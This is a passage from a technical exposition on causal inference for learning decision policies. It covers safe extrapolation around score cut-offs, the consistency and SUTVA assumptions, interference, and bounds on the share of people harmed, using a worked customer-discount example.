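In the earlier example, the firm gave a discount to customers with risk scores above 0.5, and those just above the cut-off stayed at a rate of 0.70. If customers just below it, who got no discount, stayed at a rate of 0.60, and this rate rose in a straight line to 0.90 at a score of 0, then the rate without a discount at a score of 0.45 is 0.63. With λ = 1.4, the rate with a discount at that score is at least 0.70 − 1.4 × 0.05 = 0.63, so the firm can lower its cut-off to 0.45 without any risk of doing worse. With λ = 0.4, it could lower the cut-off to 0.40.

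The records set a minimum for λ but no maximum. Above the cut-off, the stay rate with a discount changed by 0.4 per unit of score, so λ must be at least 0.4, but the rate could change faster below the cut-off. Caution may also mean withholding the discount from customers it would help. If the line above the cut-off continued below it, the discount would help every customer with a score above zero.

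Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, use such bounds to learn policies. For each policy, they find the lowest value consistent with the records and the assumption about outcomes, then choose the policy for which this worst-case value is highest. The existing rule involves no unseen outcomes, so its worst-case value is its true value. The chosen policy's worst-case value is at least as high, so if the assumption holds, the chosen policy is at least as good as the existing rule, apart from sampling error.

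To allow for sampling error, they replace the recorded averages with confidence intervals that all hold at once. With seven distinct scores and an overall error rate of 5 per cent, each interval needs a confidence level of about 99.3 per cent. The paper's *Supplemental Appendix* also shows that, for a constant benefit per good outcome, the method's possible shortfall from the best policy depends on how wide the bounds are where the best policy departs from the existing rule. The method therefore does best when most people are close to the cut-off. If there are many characteristics, the analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that each contributes separately to the outcome. Records that cover each characteristic on its own then also cover new combinations, but the assumption fails if the characteristics interact.

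Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a field experiment that randomised whether judges saw a pre-trial risk assessment. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the existing assessment, but no direct evidence about a different one, because arrestees with the same characteristics still received the same scores.

One component adds up points for factors such as a current violent offence or a pending charge, and flags arrestees with at least 4 points as at risk of committing a new violent crime. Nobody with 4 or 5 points was assessed without a flag, so the method had to use people with fewer points to bound what would have happened without one. In the draft version, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), the method raised the threshold from 4 to 6, which would remove 95 per cent of the flags. It did so when the researchers treated a new violent crime as between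 1 and 11 times as bad as a flag, so the result depends partly on a judgement about how much harm flagging does.

The draft's analysis did not change the matrix that turns risk scores into bail recommendations. The published version also concludes that some components could safely classify arrestees as lower risk, while the data are uninformative about several others. The method also keeps the existing rule when the bounds are too wide to support a change, so an unchanged component isn't necessarily a good one.

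Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, average over possible outcomes instead of using the worst case. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over how outcomes might vary, and update it with the records. They then maximise the policy's expected value while limiting the average risk that it makes a subgroup worse off. This makes it practical to search over complicated rules.

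They applied it to a security score that the American military used in the Vietnam War. Fixed tables combined 20 measures of each region into a score from 1 to 5, which commanders consulted when they planned air strikes. The learned tables rated most regions as more secure than the original tables did, and gave more weight to economic and political factors than to military ones. Nobody can now test the learned tables by using them. Some combinations of characteristics and scores never occurred, so there are no records of their outcomes and the conclusions about them depend heavily on the prior.

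### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why the records lack the action | Suitable remedy | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable policy would take it | Restrict the population or the policies | Little of practical value |
| An algorithm with logged propensities rarely took it | Pessimistic learning | Better policies that the log barely covers |
| People rarely took it, and the propensities are estimates | Small shifts in the odds, or clipping with a good outcome model | Large changes of policy, or some accuracy |
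| A written rule decided every case | Smoothness bounds and safe extrapolation | Changes far from the cut-off |
| Almost every action was unique, such as a written message | Group the actions into types | The best action within a type |
| A whole group never received it, and no similar group did | A new experiment | Time, and some losses during the experiment |

The no-discount variant belongs in the last row. With only two risk groups, the firm can't measure how similar they are, so assuming smoothness doesn't help. It can accept a possible loss of 5 points, or it can offer the discount to 100 randomly chosen low-risk customers. If their true stay rate with a discount is 0.80, the firm would lose about 10 customers because of the trial and could estimate that rate with a standard error of 4 points.

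## Consistency: the recorded action must be the action deployed

The firm's table has one row for high-risk customers with a discount, but managers can offer a discount in more than one way. Suppose they phoned 300 of these 400 customers and emailed the other 100, and that 168 of those phoned (0.56) and 32 of those emailed (0.32) stayed. In total, 200 of the 400 stayed, so the table still shows a gain of 20 points over the rate of 0.30 without a discount.

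Now suppose the firm automates its discounts and sends them all by email. If the managers' choice of channel was unrelated to how customers would respond, 32 per cent of high-risk customers would stay, and the gain would be 2 points instead of 20. Ignorability and overlap can both hold here. The forecast is wrong because the recorded discounts were delivered mostly by telephone, while the firm plans to deliver them by email.

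### Rubin's two requirements

Consistency means that the recorded outcome Y of a customer who received action a is Y(a), so the proof can replace Y(a) with Y. But writing Y(a) assumes that each customer has a single outcome under a. In 1980 Rubin named this the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It requires that no action has hidden versions that lead to different outcomes, and that the action one customer receives does not affect another customer's outcome (no interference). VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, point out that both requirements are hidden in the notation, so researchers often rely on them without saying so. The University of Oxford's course notes *Causal assumptions* suggest judging consistency and the absence of interference separately in any real case.

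*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that an action may vary between people as long as the variation does not meaningfully change its effect. VanderWeele calls this condition treatment-variation irrelevance. If Y(a, m) is the outcome under action a delivered in version m, the condition is Y(a, m) = Y(a, m′) for all versions m and m′ of a. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the delivery channel might affect whether customers stay but not how promptly they pay their bills.

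Consistency also requires that an action lead to the same outcome whether people chose it or were assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers who start continue for three months and others stop sooner, and some supplement with other milk. Mothers who started because of a programme might breastfeed for different lengths of time than mothers who started by choice, so their infants' weights might also differ.

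Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, state a weaker requirement that concerns only distributions. If an intervention gives people the action they would have taken anyway, the distribution of outcomes must stay the same. At the firm, the customers whom managers would have chosen for a discount must, as a group, respond the same way whether the discount comes from the new software or a manager.

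### Assumption, definition or theorem

Cole and Frangakis asked in 2009 whether consistency is an assumption or a definition. That depends on what Y(1) stands for. If Y(1) is the outcome under a discount delivered in whatever way it was, the recorded outcome equals Y(1) by definition, but the firm learns nothing from it about a discount delivered differently. If Y(1) is the outcome under the discount the firm plans to send, consistency is an assumption about the world and can be false.

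Judea Pearl treats consistency as a theorem. In a structural causal model, an equation determines each variable from its causes, and setting X to x replaces only the equation for X. If X would have been x anyway, the replacement changes nothing, so the outcome is the same. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, uses this account to answer the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman. They had argued that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency, because diet and exercise could lead to different death rates even if they brought a person to the same body mass index. In their view, a causal question needs a specified intervention.

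Pearl replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse the effect of a state with the effect of the means used to reach it. Tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas. By their standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, yet doctors routinely measure and discuss it. Effects of states can also guide decisions. If obesity had no effect on anything a patient cared about, a drug that did nothing but reduce obesity would be useless, even if diet and exercise helped the patient in other ways.

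Others object that the demand for well-defined interventions is itself vague. In *Authors' Reply to* (2016), a response to a letter from VanderWeele and others, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce ask what an intervention is and what makes one well defined. VanderWeele (2018), in an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes that setting X to x is well defined if each person in the population then has a unique outcome, or a unique distribution of outcomes. Pearl thinks this definition still leaves open whether obesity, or even temperature, qualifies.

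Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, doubts that "well-defined intervention" can be given a rigorous general definition, and argues that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the purpose of the study. The effect of interest must be determinate, and the available intervention must be able to reveal it. Total cholesterol fails this test for heart disease because it combines LDL, which promotes the disease, with HDL, which protects against it, so two people with the same total can face different risks. If a diet lowered total cholesterol and heart disease fell by 20 per cent, that result would depend on which component the diet had changed. The same diet might still be a well-defined intervention for another health outcome.

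Practice seems uneven. Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) titled their evaluation of the well-defined intervention assumption in applied epidemiology *Inconsistent consistency*. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* argues that there is a strong case that no exposure in epidemiology satisfies consistency in the strictest sense. It recommends that researchers state which variations of an exposure an estimate combines and how they are likely to differ.

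Much of this dispute does not matter to an organisation choosing a policy. On either view, a firm offering a discount has to say how the discount will reach the customer. Pearl accepts that an instruction such as "exercise at least half an hour each day" covers several different actions and, without further assumptions, has a range of effects instead of one. "Give a discount by phone or email" is an instruction of the same kind. Pearl also accepts that a real policy may have side effects that an ideal change to a single variable would not have, but answers that a model can handle these side effects if it includes them.

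### What an adjusted comparison estimates

An analyst who ignores versions still estimates something meaningful. Let M(a) be the version a customer would have received under action a. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that, under the right conditions, the regression formula identifies:

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

At the firm, this is the difference between giving everyone a discount in whatever way the managers would have delivered it and giving no one a discount. The analyst doesn't need to know who received which version, because the recorded average reflects the mix of versions. Among high-risk customers, that average is 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.50.

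The result requires ignorability for the action, but having several versions of the action adds to the list of confounders. The paper's example has two health plans, each covering half of the population. Under the first plan 20 per cent of members have surgery, and under the second 60 per cent do. The outcome occurs at a rate of 0.5 without surgery, 0.7 with surgeon 1 and 0.9 with surgeon 2. Surgeon 1 performs 42 per cent of the operations under the first plan and 72 per cent under the second. If everyone had surgery, surgeon 1 would perform 57 per cent of the operations, and the rate would be 0.57 × 0.7 + 0.43 × 0.9 = 0.786. Surgery therefore raises the rate by 28.6 percentage points.

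A raw comparison gives 27.1 points, because three quarters of the people who had surgery belonged to the plan that relied more on surgeon 1. The plan affects the outcome only through surgery and the choice of surgeon, but the analyst still has to adjust for it. The earlier advice to leave out variables that affect only the action therefore doesn't cover a variable that also affects the version. Such a variable is a confounder, and overlap must hold given that variable too.

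Judging whether past actions helped the people who received them requires less. If there is only one way of not receiving the action, the analyst does not need to adjust for variables such as the health plan. The recorded outcomes of the treated people already reflect the versions they received, so the analyst only has to estimate how they would have fared without the action.

Evaluating a particular version requires more. The firm must have recorded the channel, each channel must have had some chance of occurring at every relevant X, and Y(a, m) must be independent of both the action and the version given X. With these assumptions, the firm can value any mix of channels:

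| Delivery of the discount to high-risk customers | Stay rate | Gain | Value of "discount the high-risk customers only" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All by phone | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| As the managers did it | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Half by phone, half by email | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| All by email | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The estimated 2-point gain by email has a standard error of about 6.5 points because it compares two groups of 100, so the true gain could be somewhat larger or smaller. Confounding of the channel is a bigger worry. If managers phoned the customers who seemed open to persuasion and emailed the rest, the customers they phoned might also have responded well to an email. Without any assumption about the channel, the stay rate with emailed discounts could be anywhere from 32/500 = 0.064 to 432/500 = 0.864.

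In *Causal inference with multiple versions of treatment and application to personalized medicine*, Béal and Latouche (2020) use these formulas to evaluate algorithms that choose cancer drugs from a tumour's genetic profile. They treat "a targeted drug" as the action and the particular drug as its version. An algorithm's value depends on how patients with each profile respond to the drug it picks. Estimating that response requires that some patients with that profile received that drug. They compare the algorithm with a single standard treatment, with doctors' own choices among the same drugs, and with a random choice among them. The comparison with doctors uses the overall formula, since the records already contain the mix of drugs that doctors chose.

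On simulated data, their method had less bias and variance than a simple difference between the treatment groups. They also checked it on data from experiments in which researchers had implanted pieces of each patient's tumour in several cloned mice and given the mice different drugs. This comes close to observing every potential outcome for the same tumour.

### From recorded actions to deployed ones

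Many records pool different doses under one label. *Testing the Stable Unit Treatment Variance Assumption (SUTVA) Within Cochrane Reviews* examines trials of antimicrobial drugs to prevent pneumonia in ventilated patients. It counts at least a dozen regimens within one class of these treatments, and the regimens could also differ in dose, route and timing. An average over such trials may not reflect the effect of the regimen a particular hospital would adopt.

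Analysts create the same problem when they reduce a dose to yes or no, such as exercising for at least 30 minutes a day. VanderWeele and Hernán show that, if the dose itself is unconfounded given X, the adjusted comparison corresponds to a trial with two groups. Each person in the first group exercises for a time drawn at random from the times of similar people who did at least 30 minutes. Each person in the second exercises for a time drawn at random from the times of similar people who did less. A campaign that gets inactive people to do exactly 30 minutes is a different intervention and would probably achieve less, because many people in the active group exercised for longer.

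For some variables, no practical policy corresponds to the estimate. VanderWeele and Hernán compared older adults whose loneliness score was above 35, on a scale from 20 to 80, with those at or below 35. The lonelier group later scored 2.44 points higher on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). The matching intervention would assign people levels of loneliness at random, which nobody could realistically do. The estimate also doesn't show what a befriending service would achieve, because the service could affect depression in ways other than by reducing loneliness.

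Like the judges who received bail recommendations, managers might not follow the advice. Suppose the firm's software recommends a discount for every high-risk customer, but managers follow it in only 60 per cent of cases. If the customers who get the discount are typical of the high-risk group, the stay rate is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. If managers skip only customers who would have stayed anyway, the firm loses nothing. The value of the recommendations therefore depends on which ones managers ignore, as well as how many.

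Patients may also stop taking a drug. Langevin (2026) studied four options, including no treatment, for hepatitis C in people who also had HIV. The paper measures adherence as the share of the prescribed period during which the patient took the drug. Treating adherence as all or nothing biases the estimated effects, and it can lead to the wrong choice of drug if patients adhere better to some drugs than to others.

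For example, suppose drug A cures 95 per cent of patients who complete it and drug B cures 85 per cent, and either drug cures 20 per cent of those who stop early. If 60 per cent of patients complete A and 95 per cent complete B, prescribing A cures 65 per cent of patients and prescribing B cures about 82 per cent. A policy learned only from patients who completed their treatment would choose A.

One remedy is to define the action as the prescription or recommendation, just as it can be defined as the offer of a discount. The recorded effect then depends on how often people adhered at the time, so the estimate applies to a new policy only if adherence stays the same. Managers who distrust a new system may follow it less often than the old one, and a clinic that adds reminder calls may raise completion of drug A enough to change which drug is the better choice.

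The people who carry out an action can change too. VanderWeele and Hernán note that a health service can't have its best surgeon perform every operation, so the useful estimate for policy is often an average over surgeons of differing skill. That average changes if the service doubles the number of operations and has to hire less experienced surgeons. They add that a claim such as "treatment is better than control" always refers to how versions of each are currently assigned. If the best version of the control was rare, giving it to everyone might work better than the treatment.

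Sometimes the version of an action is outside anyone's control. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* deals with liver transplants, where donated livers differ in quality and so lead to different survival. Not receiving a transplant has only one version, so it is simpler to estimate how transplanted patients would have fared without a transplant than how patients on the waiting list would fare with one.

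### How far versions could change the answer

If the firm never recorded the channel, it can still ask how much the difference between recorded and deployed discounts would have to matter. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, introduce a parameter K for this purpose. For each person, they compare the chance of the outcome when an action arises naturally with the chance when an intervention imposes the same action. K is the average of this gap for the action minus the average gap for no action:

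K = average of [ (natural − imposed, with the action) − (natural − imposed, without it) ]

The true effect of the intervention is then the natural difference minus K. If the natural difference lies between L and U after allowing for confounding, the effect lies between L − K and U − K.

For the firm's high-risk customers, the natural difference is 0.20 if ignorability holds. When the discount is emailed, the gap is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 with the discount and zero without it, so K = 0.18 and the effect is 0.02. Even without knowing the two rates, the firm could calculate that the discount stops helping once K reaches 0.20. It would then have to judge whether an email could plausibly be 20 points less effective than the managers' usual approach.

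Knaeble and colleagues apply the method to data on marijuana and hard drugs from 6,605 people. Marijuana users were 11.4 times as likely as non-users to use hard drugs. The researchers used twin studies to set a limit on how much people could differ from conception, and found that such differences left at least 15 percentage points of the association unexplained. But marijuana use may come with other events, such as alcohol use or a run of misfortunes, that a policy aimed only at marijuana would not change. The researchers consider a K of 0.15 or more plausible, in which case marijuana itself might have no effect.

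Randomisation alone does not make K zero. In a trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, people who knew they had received it might have taken fewer precautions, and people who knew they had not might have taken more. The trial would then have measured the combined effect of the vaccine and these changes in behaviour. Because the trial was double-blind and placebo-controlled, Knaeble and colleagues think it reasonable to take K as roughly zero.

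Analysts cannot estimate K from the records, just as they cannot estimate Λ. K is also an average over the population, so it could be zero even if the new channel harms one group and helps another. A firm that targets its discounts therefore needs a separate value for each group.

It can also be unclear whether a factor is a version of the action or a confounder. In another of their examples, golfers who putt on their second shot finish the hole in two strokes far more often than golfers who use an iron, mainly because golfers putt when the ball is on the green. The ball's position affects both the choice of club and the score, so most analysts would call it a confounder. Knaeble and colleagues count it as a version because it arises after the golfer starts the hole. An analyst who has already allowed for such a factor through Λ should not count it again in K.

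### When one unit's action affects another

Vaccination protects people who did not receive the vaccine, and a new teaching method affects a whole classroom. Here a person's outcome depends on other people's actions as well as their own, which researchers call interference. Y(1) then has no single value, because a vaccinated person's outcome differs between a town where nobody else is vaccinated and one where almost everyone is.

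A programme with limited capacity creates interference even when its clients never meet. Suppose each of the firm's discounts comes with a call from an adviser, and the advisers have a fixed number of hours. The managers gave 500 discounts. "Discount everyone" would double the number of calls and halve the time for each, so we can no longer infer its value of 0.65 from the records. "Discount the high-risk customers only" also involves 500 calls, so its value is still 0.70 if all calls take equally long and the workload matters only through the number of calls.

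The firm can still rank these policies if it assumes that extra adviser time never makes a customer more likely to leave. The recorded stay rates are then upper limits for a policy that makes more calls, so "discount everyone" is worth at most 0.65 and remains the worse choice. This ranking also depends on all calls taking the same amount of time. If calls to high-risk customers take twice as long, the managers' 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk calls used 900 units of time, while 500 high-risk calls would use 1,000. The value of 0.70 is then an upper limit too, and to rank the policies the firm would need to know how quickly calls lose their effect as advisers spend less time on each.

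In general, when everyone in the records faced the same workload, an adjusted comparison shows what happens if one customer's action changes while everyone else's stays the same. It is a reasonable guide to a small policy change or to reallocating a fixed number of places, but not to a large expansion.

To learn about an expansion, the firm needs groups that operated at different scales. It could randomly choose ten branches to offer the discount to a quarter of their customers and ten others to offer it to three quarters. If customers of one branch do not affect those of another, each branch can be treated as a unit and its scale as the action, but the firm then has 20 units instead of thousands. If branches' stay rates naturally vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference in average stay rate between the two sets of branches has a standard error of about 2.2 points, however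 many customers each branch serves. If the firm uses past records instead of an experiment, ignorability and overlap must hold for the branches' choice of scale.

The same difficulty arises when competitors react to prices. Suppose a shop sells 100 items a day at $10 each that cost it $5 each, for a profit of $500. It sends $1 coupons to a few randomly chosen customers and finds that they buy 30 per cent more. It would expect to sell 130 items and make a profit of $520 if it charged everyone $9. The competitor across the road did not notice a few coupons, but it would notice a new price in the window. If the competitor matched the cut and the shop sold only 105 items, the shop's profit would be $420.

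The shop can learn from the coupons how customers respond while the competitor's price stays the same, but the decision also depends on what the competitor does. If these figures are right, the cut pays only if the chance that the competitor matches it is below 20 per cent, since 520 − 100 × 0.2 = 500. The shop cannot learn that chance from experiments with individual customers unless it sends enough coupons for the competitor to react.

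Past price changes across whole towns can reveal it, if the shop belongs to a chain and the reasons for those changes satisfy ignorability. The analyst compares towns and counts the competitor's response as part of the effect. Adjusting for the competitor's later price would remove the reaction the chain needs to know about. The airline trial of upgrade prices compared whole markets, so its measured gain includes any reaction by competitors within those markets during the trial. Town-level comparisons fail if the competitor sets one national price, because a cut in one town then affects the others. They can also mislead if the competitor responds differently to a permanent pricing policy than it did to occasional sales.

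## Conditional effects and individual effects

If ignorability, overlap and consistency all hold and the firm has unlimited records, it knows that high-risk customers stay at a rate of 0.50 with a discount and 0.30 without one, so their CATE is 0.20. No single customer has an effect of 0.20, because the individual treatment effect (ITE), Y(1) − Y(0), is 1 for a customer who stays only with the discount, −1 for one who stays only without it, and 0 for everyone else. The CATE is the share of high-risk customers the discount helps minus the share it harms, so many different pairs of shares would give a CATE of 0.20.

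### Why the records cannot fix the shares

The three assumptions identify the whole distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) at each value of X, not only their averages. The earlier proof shows this if we replace Y with an indicator that Y is at most some value y. The assumptions don't identify the joint distribution of Y(1) and Y(0), because no record contains both.

Let h be the share of high-risk customers whom the discount harms. The two stay rates then determine the other three shares:

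| | Would leave without discount | Would stay without discount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay with discount | 0.20 + h | 0.30 − h | 0.50 |
| Would leave with discount | 0.50 − h | h | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.30. The share the discount helps, 0.20 + h, therefore lies between 0.20 and 0.50.

The records cannot narrow these ranges. Suppose the 500 high-risk customers are divided into the four types in the table, with any h between 0 and 0.30, and the managers give a discount to 80 per cent of each type. Ignorability, overlap and consistency all hold, the first because a customer's type has no influence on who gets a discount. The share of the group that receives a discount and stays is 0.8 × (0.20 + h + 0.30 − h) = 0.40, or 200 customers. The share that receives no discount and stays is 0.2 × (0.30 − h + h) = 0.06, or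 30 customers. Both figures match the firm's records and are the same for every h. A randomised trial would only replace 0.8 with another fixed probability, so it could not reveal h either.

Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that the share of people harmed by a change of policy can be identified from the data only in degenerate cases. In these cases, for almost everyone whose action changes, X predicts the outcome under at least one of the actions with certainty.

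Average effects avoid this problem because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Other summaries lack this property. Suppose half of customers bring in $100 and half bring in $200, with or without a discount. The discount may change nobody's revenue, or it may raise revenue from $100 to $200 for half of the customers and lower it from $200 to $100 for the other half.

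Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026), in *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes*, face the same problem when each outcome is a curve, such as a patient's weight in the months after starting a weight-loss drug. If patients lose weight and regain it at different times, an ordinary average flattens the rebound, so they average the shapes of the curves. They can identify the difference between the typical curves with and without treatment, but not the typical shape of the individual differences, because that would require observing both curves for the same patient.

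### A positive average and a negative individual effect

Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives an example in which the two effects have different signs. Each unit has a recorded characteristic X with standard deviation 1 and an unrecorded one, Z, with standard deviation 3. Both are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is ρ. The chance of receiving the action depends only on X, so ignorability holds. The outcome is Y = 3 + A + A(X + Z) + noise, which gives:

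ITE = 1 + X + Z

CATE = 1 + X + E(Z | X) = 1 + (1 + 3ρ)X

If ρ = −1/3, the CATE is 1 at every X, so a policy based on X would treat everyone. But units with the same X still differ in Z, so their individual effects vary with a standard deviation of about 2.8, and about 36 per cent of units have a negative effect.

Neither more records nor a better estimate of the CATE would reduce the variation in individual effects at a given X. In Vegetabile's simulations with 2,500 records and ρ = −0.3, a simple regression estimated the CATE with a typical error of about 0.11, while individual effects at each X had a standard deviation of about 2.9.

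Vegetabile wrote the paper because machine-learning researchers had begun to say their methods estimated "individual treatment effects". Most of these methods condition on recorded characteristics and assume ignorability, so they estimate the CATE. A manager who sees the label could read an "individual effect" of 0.20 as a prediction about one customer.

A person's CATE also depends on which characteristics the analyst uses. In another of Vegetabile's examples, a randomised trial, the CATE is x₁² + 1 given x₁ and 3 − x₂² given x₂. Someone with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2 belongs to one group that gains 1 on average and to another that loses 1 on average, and both averages are correct. Using more characteristics generally brings the CATE closer to the ITE but weakens overlap.

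The ITE may not be a fixed number. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (Bynum, Perrett and colleagues, 2026) considers a school district that tests a new curriculum in a randomised trial. A student's score depends partly on the year, chance and measurement error, so the effect on that student during the trial can differ from the effect a year later. The paper shows that different definitions of the effect can give different signs for the same student, even when randomisation is perfect and the statistical model is correct. It suggests that researchers report estimates for several definitions. For a district choosing next year's curriculum, the useful definition is the effect averaged over next year's conditions.

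### Bounds for whole policies

Kallus gives the tightest possible bounds on the share of people harmed when ignorability and overlap hold. Within each group, the share harmed by a discount is at least the size of the CATE if the CATE is negative, and at least zero otherwise. It is at most the share who would stay without the discount or the share who would leave with it, whichever is smaller. Low-risk customers stay at a rate of 0.80 with a discount and 0.90 without one, so the share harmed is between 0.10 and 0.20.

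Compared with giving no discounts, "discount everyone" therefore harms between 5 and 25 per cent of all customers. If the firm ignored risk and used only the overall rates of 0.65 and 0.60, the range would be 0 to 35 per cent. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) shows that dividing people into the right two groups is enough to reach either the best lower bound or the best upper bound. For the lower bound, the groups are people with positive CATEs and people with negative CATEs.

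Even the best policy may choose the wrong action for many people. Giving discounts only to high-risk customers could harm up to 30 per cent of them. It could also deny a discount to customers who would stay only if they had one, who may make up as much as 10 per cent of the low-risk group. Overall, the policy could be wrong for anywhere from zero to 20 per cent of all customers.

### Assumptions that would narrow the shares

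Monotonicity is the assumption that the discount never drives anyone away. If it holds for high-risk customers, then h = 0 and the discount helps exactly 20 per cent of them. It fails for low-risk customers, because the discount harms at least 10 per cent of them. It is doubtful for high-risk customers too, because the offer may also prompt them to look at competitors.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes a partial test of monotonicity that compares a trial with observational records. To pass, the overall outcome rate in the records must be no lower than the trial's rate without the action and no higher than its rate with the action. The test fails in the firm's second world, where hidden confounding reverses the effect, because the trial's rate is 0.50 with the action and 0.54 without it. If ignorability holds, however, the overall rate is a weighted average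 of the two trial rates, so any group with a positive CATE passes.

Y(0) and Y(1) could also be independent given X. The discount would then help 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 of high-risk customers and harm 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, derive this formula for models that include every cause of the outcome, so that any remaining variation is pure chance. A file with only two risk groups leaves out many causes. For example, customers who dislike switching probably stay with or without the discount, which would make both shares smaller than the formula implies.

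Watson and Beckers also propose a weaker form of monotonicity, in which the action never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, whatever their hidden characteristics, but can still harm an individual by chance. At the firm, their formula lowers the maximum share harmed from 0.30 to about 0.19. But this assumption also rules out customers whom an offer makes more likely to leave, and the retention experiments suggest that such customers exist.

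| Assumption about high-risk customers | Share harmed | Share helped |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the usual three | 0 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Discount never lowers the chance of staying | 0 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Potential outcomes independent given risk | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Discount never harms | 0 | 0.20 |

The most credible cases are those where the outcome of one action is certain. If detention always prevents a defendant from committing a new crime before trial, then it cannot cause such a crime, and the share of defendants it prevents from committing one is the crime rate under release.

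An analyst might instead give the same person both actions at different times, but this reveals the ITE only if nothing relevant changes in between. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) cites a trial that gave each participant two formulations of a drug, each more than once. Even with this repetition, the average over all participants was a better guide to the difference between the formulations for an individual participant than that participant's own results.

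### When a decision needs more than the CATE

Choosing a policy that maximises the average outcome requires knowing only the sign of the CATE at each X. If the firm offers the discount to 100 high-risk customers, it expects to keep 20 more of them, whether the discount retains 20 who would have left and drives none away, or retains 50 and drives away 30 who would have stayed.

The two cases differ if the firm considers it worse to drive a customer away than to fail to keep one. Suppose it counts each customer harmed as 1 + λ times as important as each customer helped. The net benefit of a discount is then:

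(0.20 + h) − (1 + λ)h = 0.20 − λh

With λ = 0, the unknown h does not affect the decision. With λ = 2, so that harm counts three times as much, the discount is worthwhile only if h is below 0.10, and the records cannot show whether it is. For any λ below 2/3, the records are enough to show that the discount is worthwhile, because h is at most 0.30.

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that under ignorability and overlap, the data can rank policies if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, and generally cannot otherwise. For instance, the firm could penalize each discount it gives to a customer who would have stayed anyway. Nobody observed whether that customer would have stayed, but the penalty depends only on Y(0), and the average of Y(0) at each X can be identified from the records. With two actions, the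 penalty also adds nothing new, because rewarding each customer who stays without a discount ranks policies in exactly the same way.

With three actions, these penalties can change the best policy in ways that no ordinary objective could reproduce. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That regret depends on a single potential outcome, so the data are enough to evaluate it. An extra penalty could also apply when a released defendant commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes, so evaluating it requires a further assumption, such as monotonicity.

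Whether a duty to "do no harm" requires such a penalty depends on what harm means. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) distinguishes two definitions. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient receives a treatment that makes people with the same relevant characteristics worse off on average. The second definition does not involve the joint distribution, as *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) points out.

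Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the second definition is closer to modern medical ethics. When trials show that a new drug is as good as the standard one, a doctor who prescribes it meets the usual standard of care, even though some patients might have done better on the old drug. The first definition also depends on which action counts as the default. With λ = 2, a firm that currently gives no discounts cannot tell whether to start offering them to high-risk customers. A firm that already gives them should continue, because withdrawing them would harm at least 20 per cent of the group and harm more people than it helped.

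### Mueller and Pearl against Dawid and Senn

Mueller and Pearl argue that treatment decisions should aim at the individual effect, and that observational data can reveal dangers that trial data do not. In their invented example, 49 per cent of patients in a trial of a drug for a deadly disease survive with it and 21 per cent without it, among men and women alike. After approval, 70 per cent of each sex choose to take the drug. Among men, 70 per cent survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27 per cent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 per cent of those who do not.

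Mueller and Pearl apply bounds from Tian and Pearl (2000), *Probabilities of Causation*, and find that the drug saves 28 per cent of women and kills none, while it saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent. The bounds usually give ranges, but Mueller and Pearl chose the numbers in their example so that each range shrinks to a single value.

The result for men follows from the same subtraction that recovered outcomes by managers' intentions. If every man took the drug, 49 per cent would survive. The men who choose it already account for 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, so none of the men who avoid it would survive if they took it. Since 70 per cent of those men survive without it, the drug would kill 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 of all men. If no man took the drug, 21 per cent would survive. The men who avoid it account for all of these survivors, so every man who chooses it would die without it. Since 70 per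 cent of the men who choose it survive, the drug saves 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 of all men.

Dawid and Senn consider this approach dangerously misguided. If a doctor does not know whether a man would choose to take the drug, treating him gives him the best chance of survival, 49 per cent rather than 21 per cent. A doctor who requires the chance of benefit to be more than three times the chance of harm would leave him untreated, because 0.49 is less than three times 0.21. If all doctors followed that rule, 28 more men in every 100 would die.

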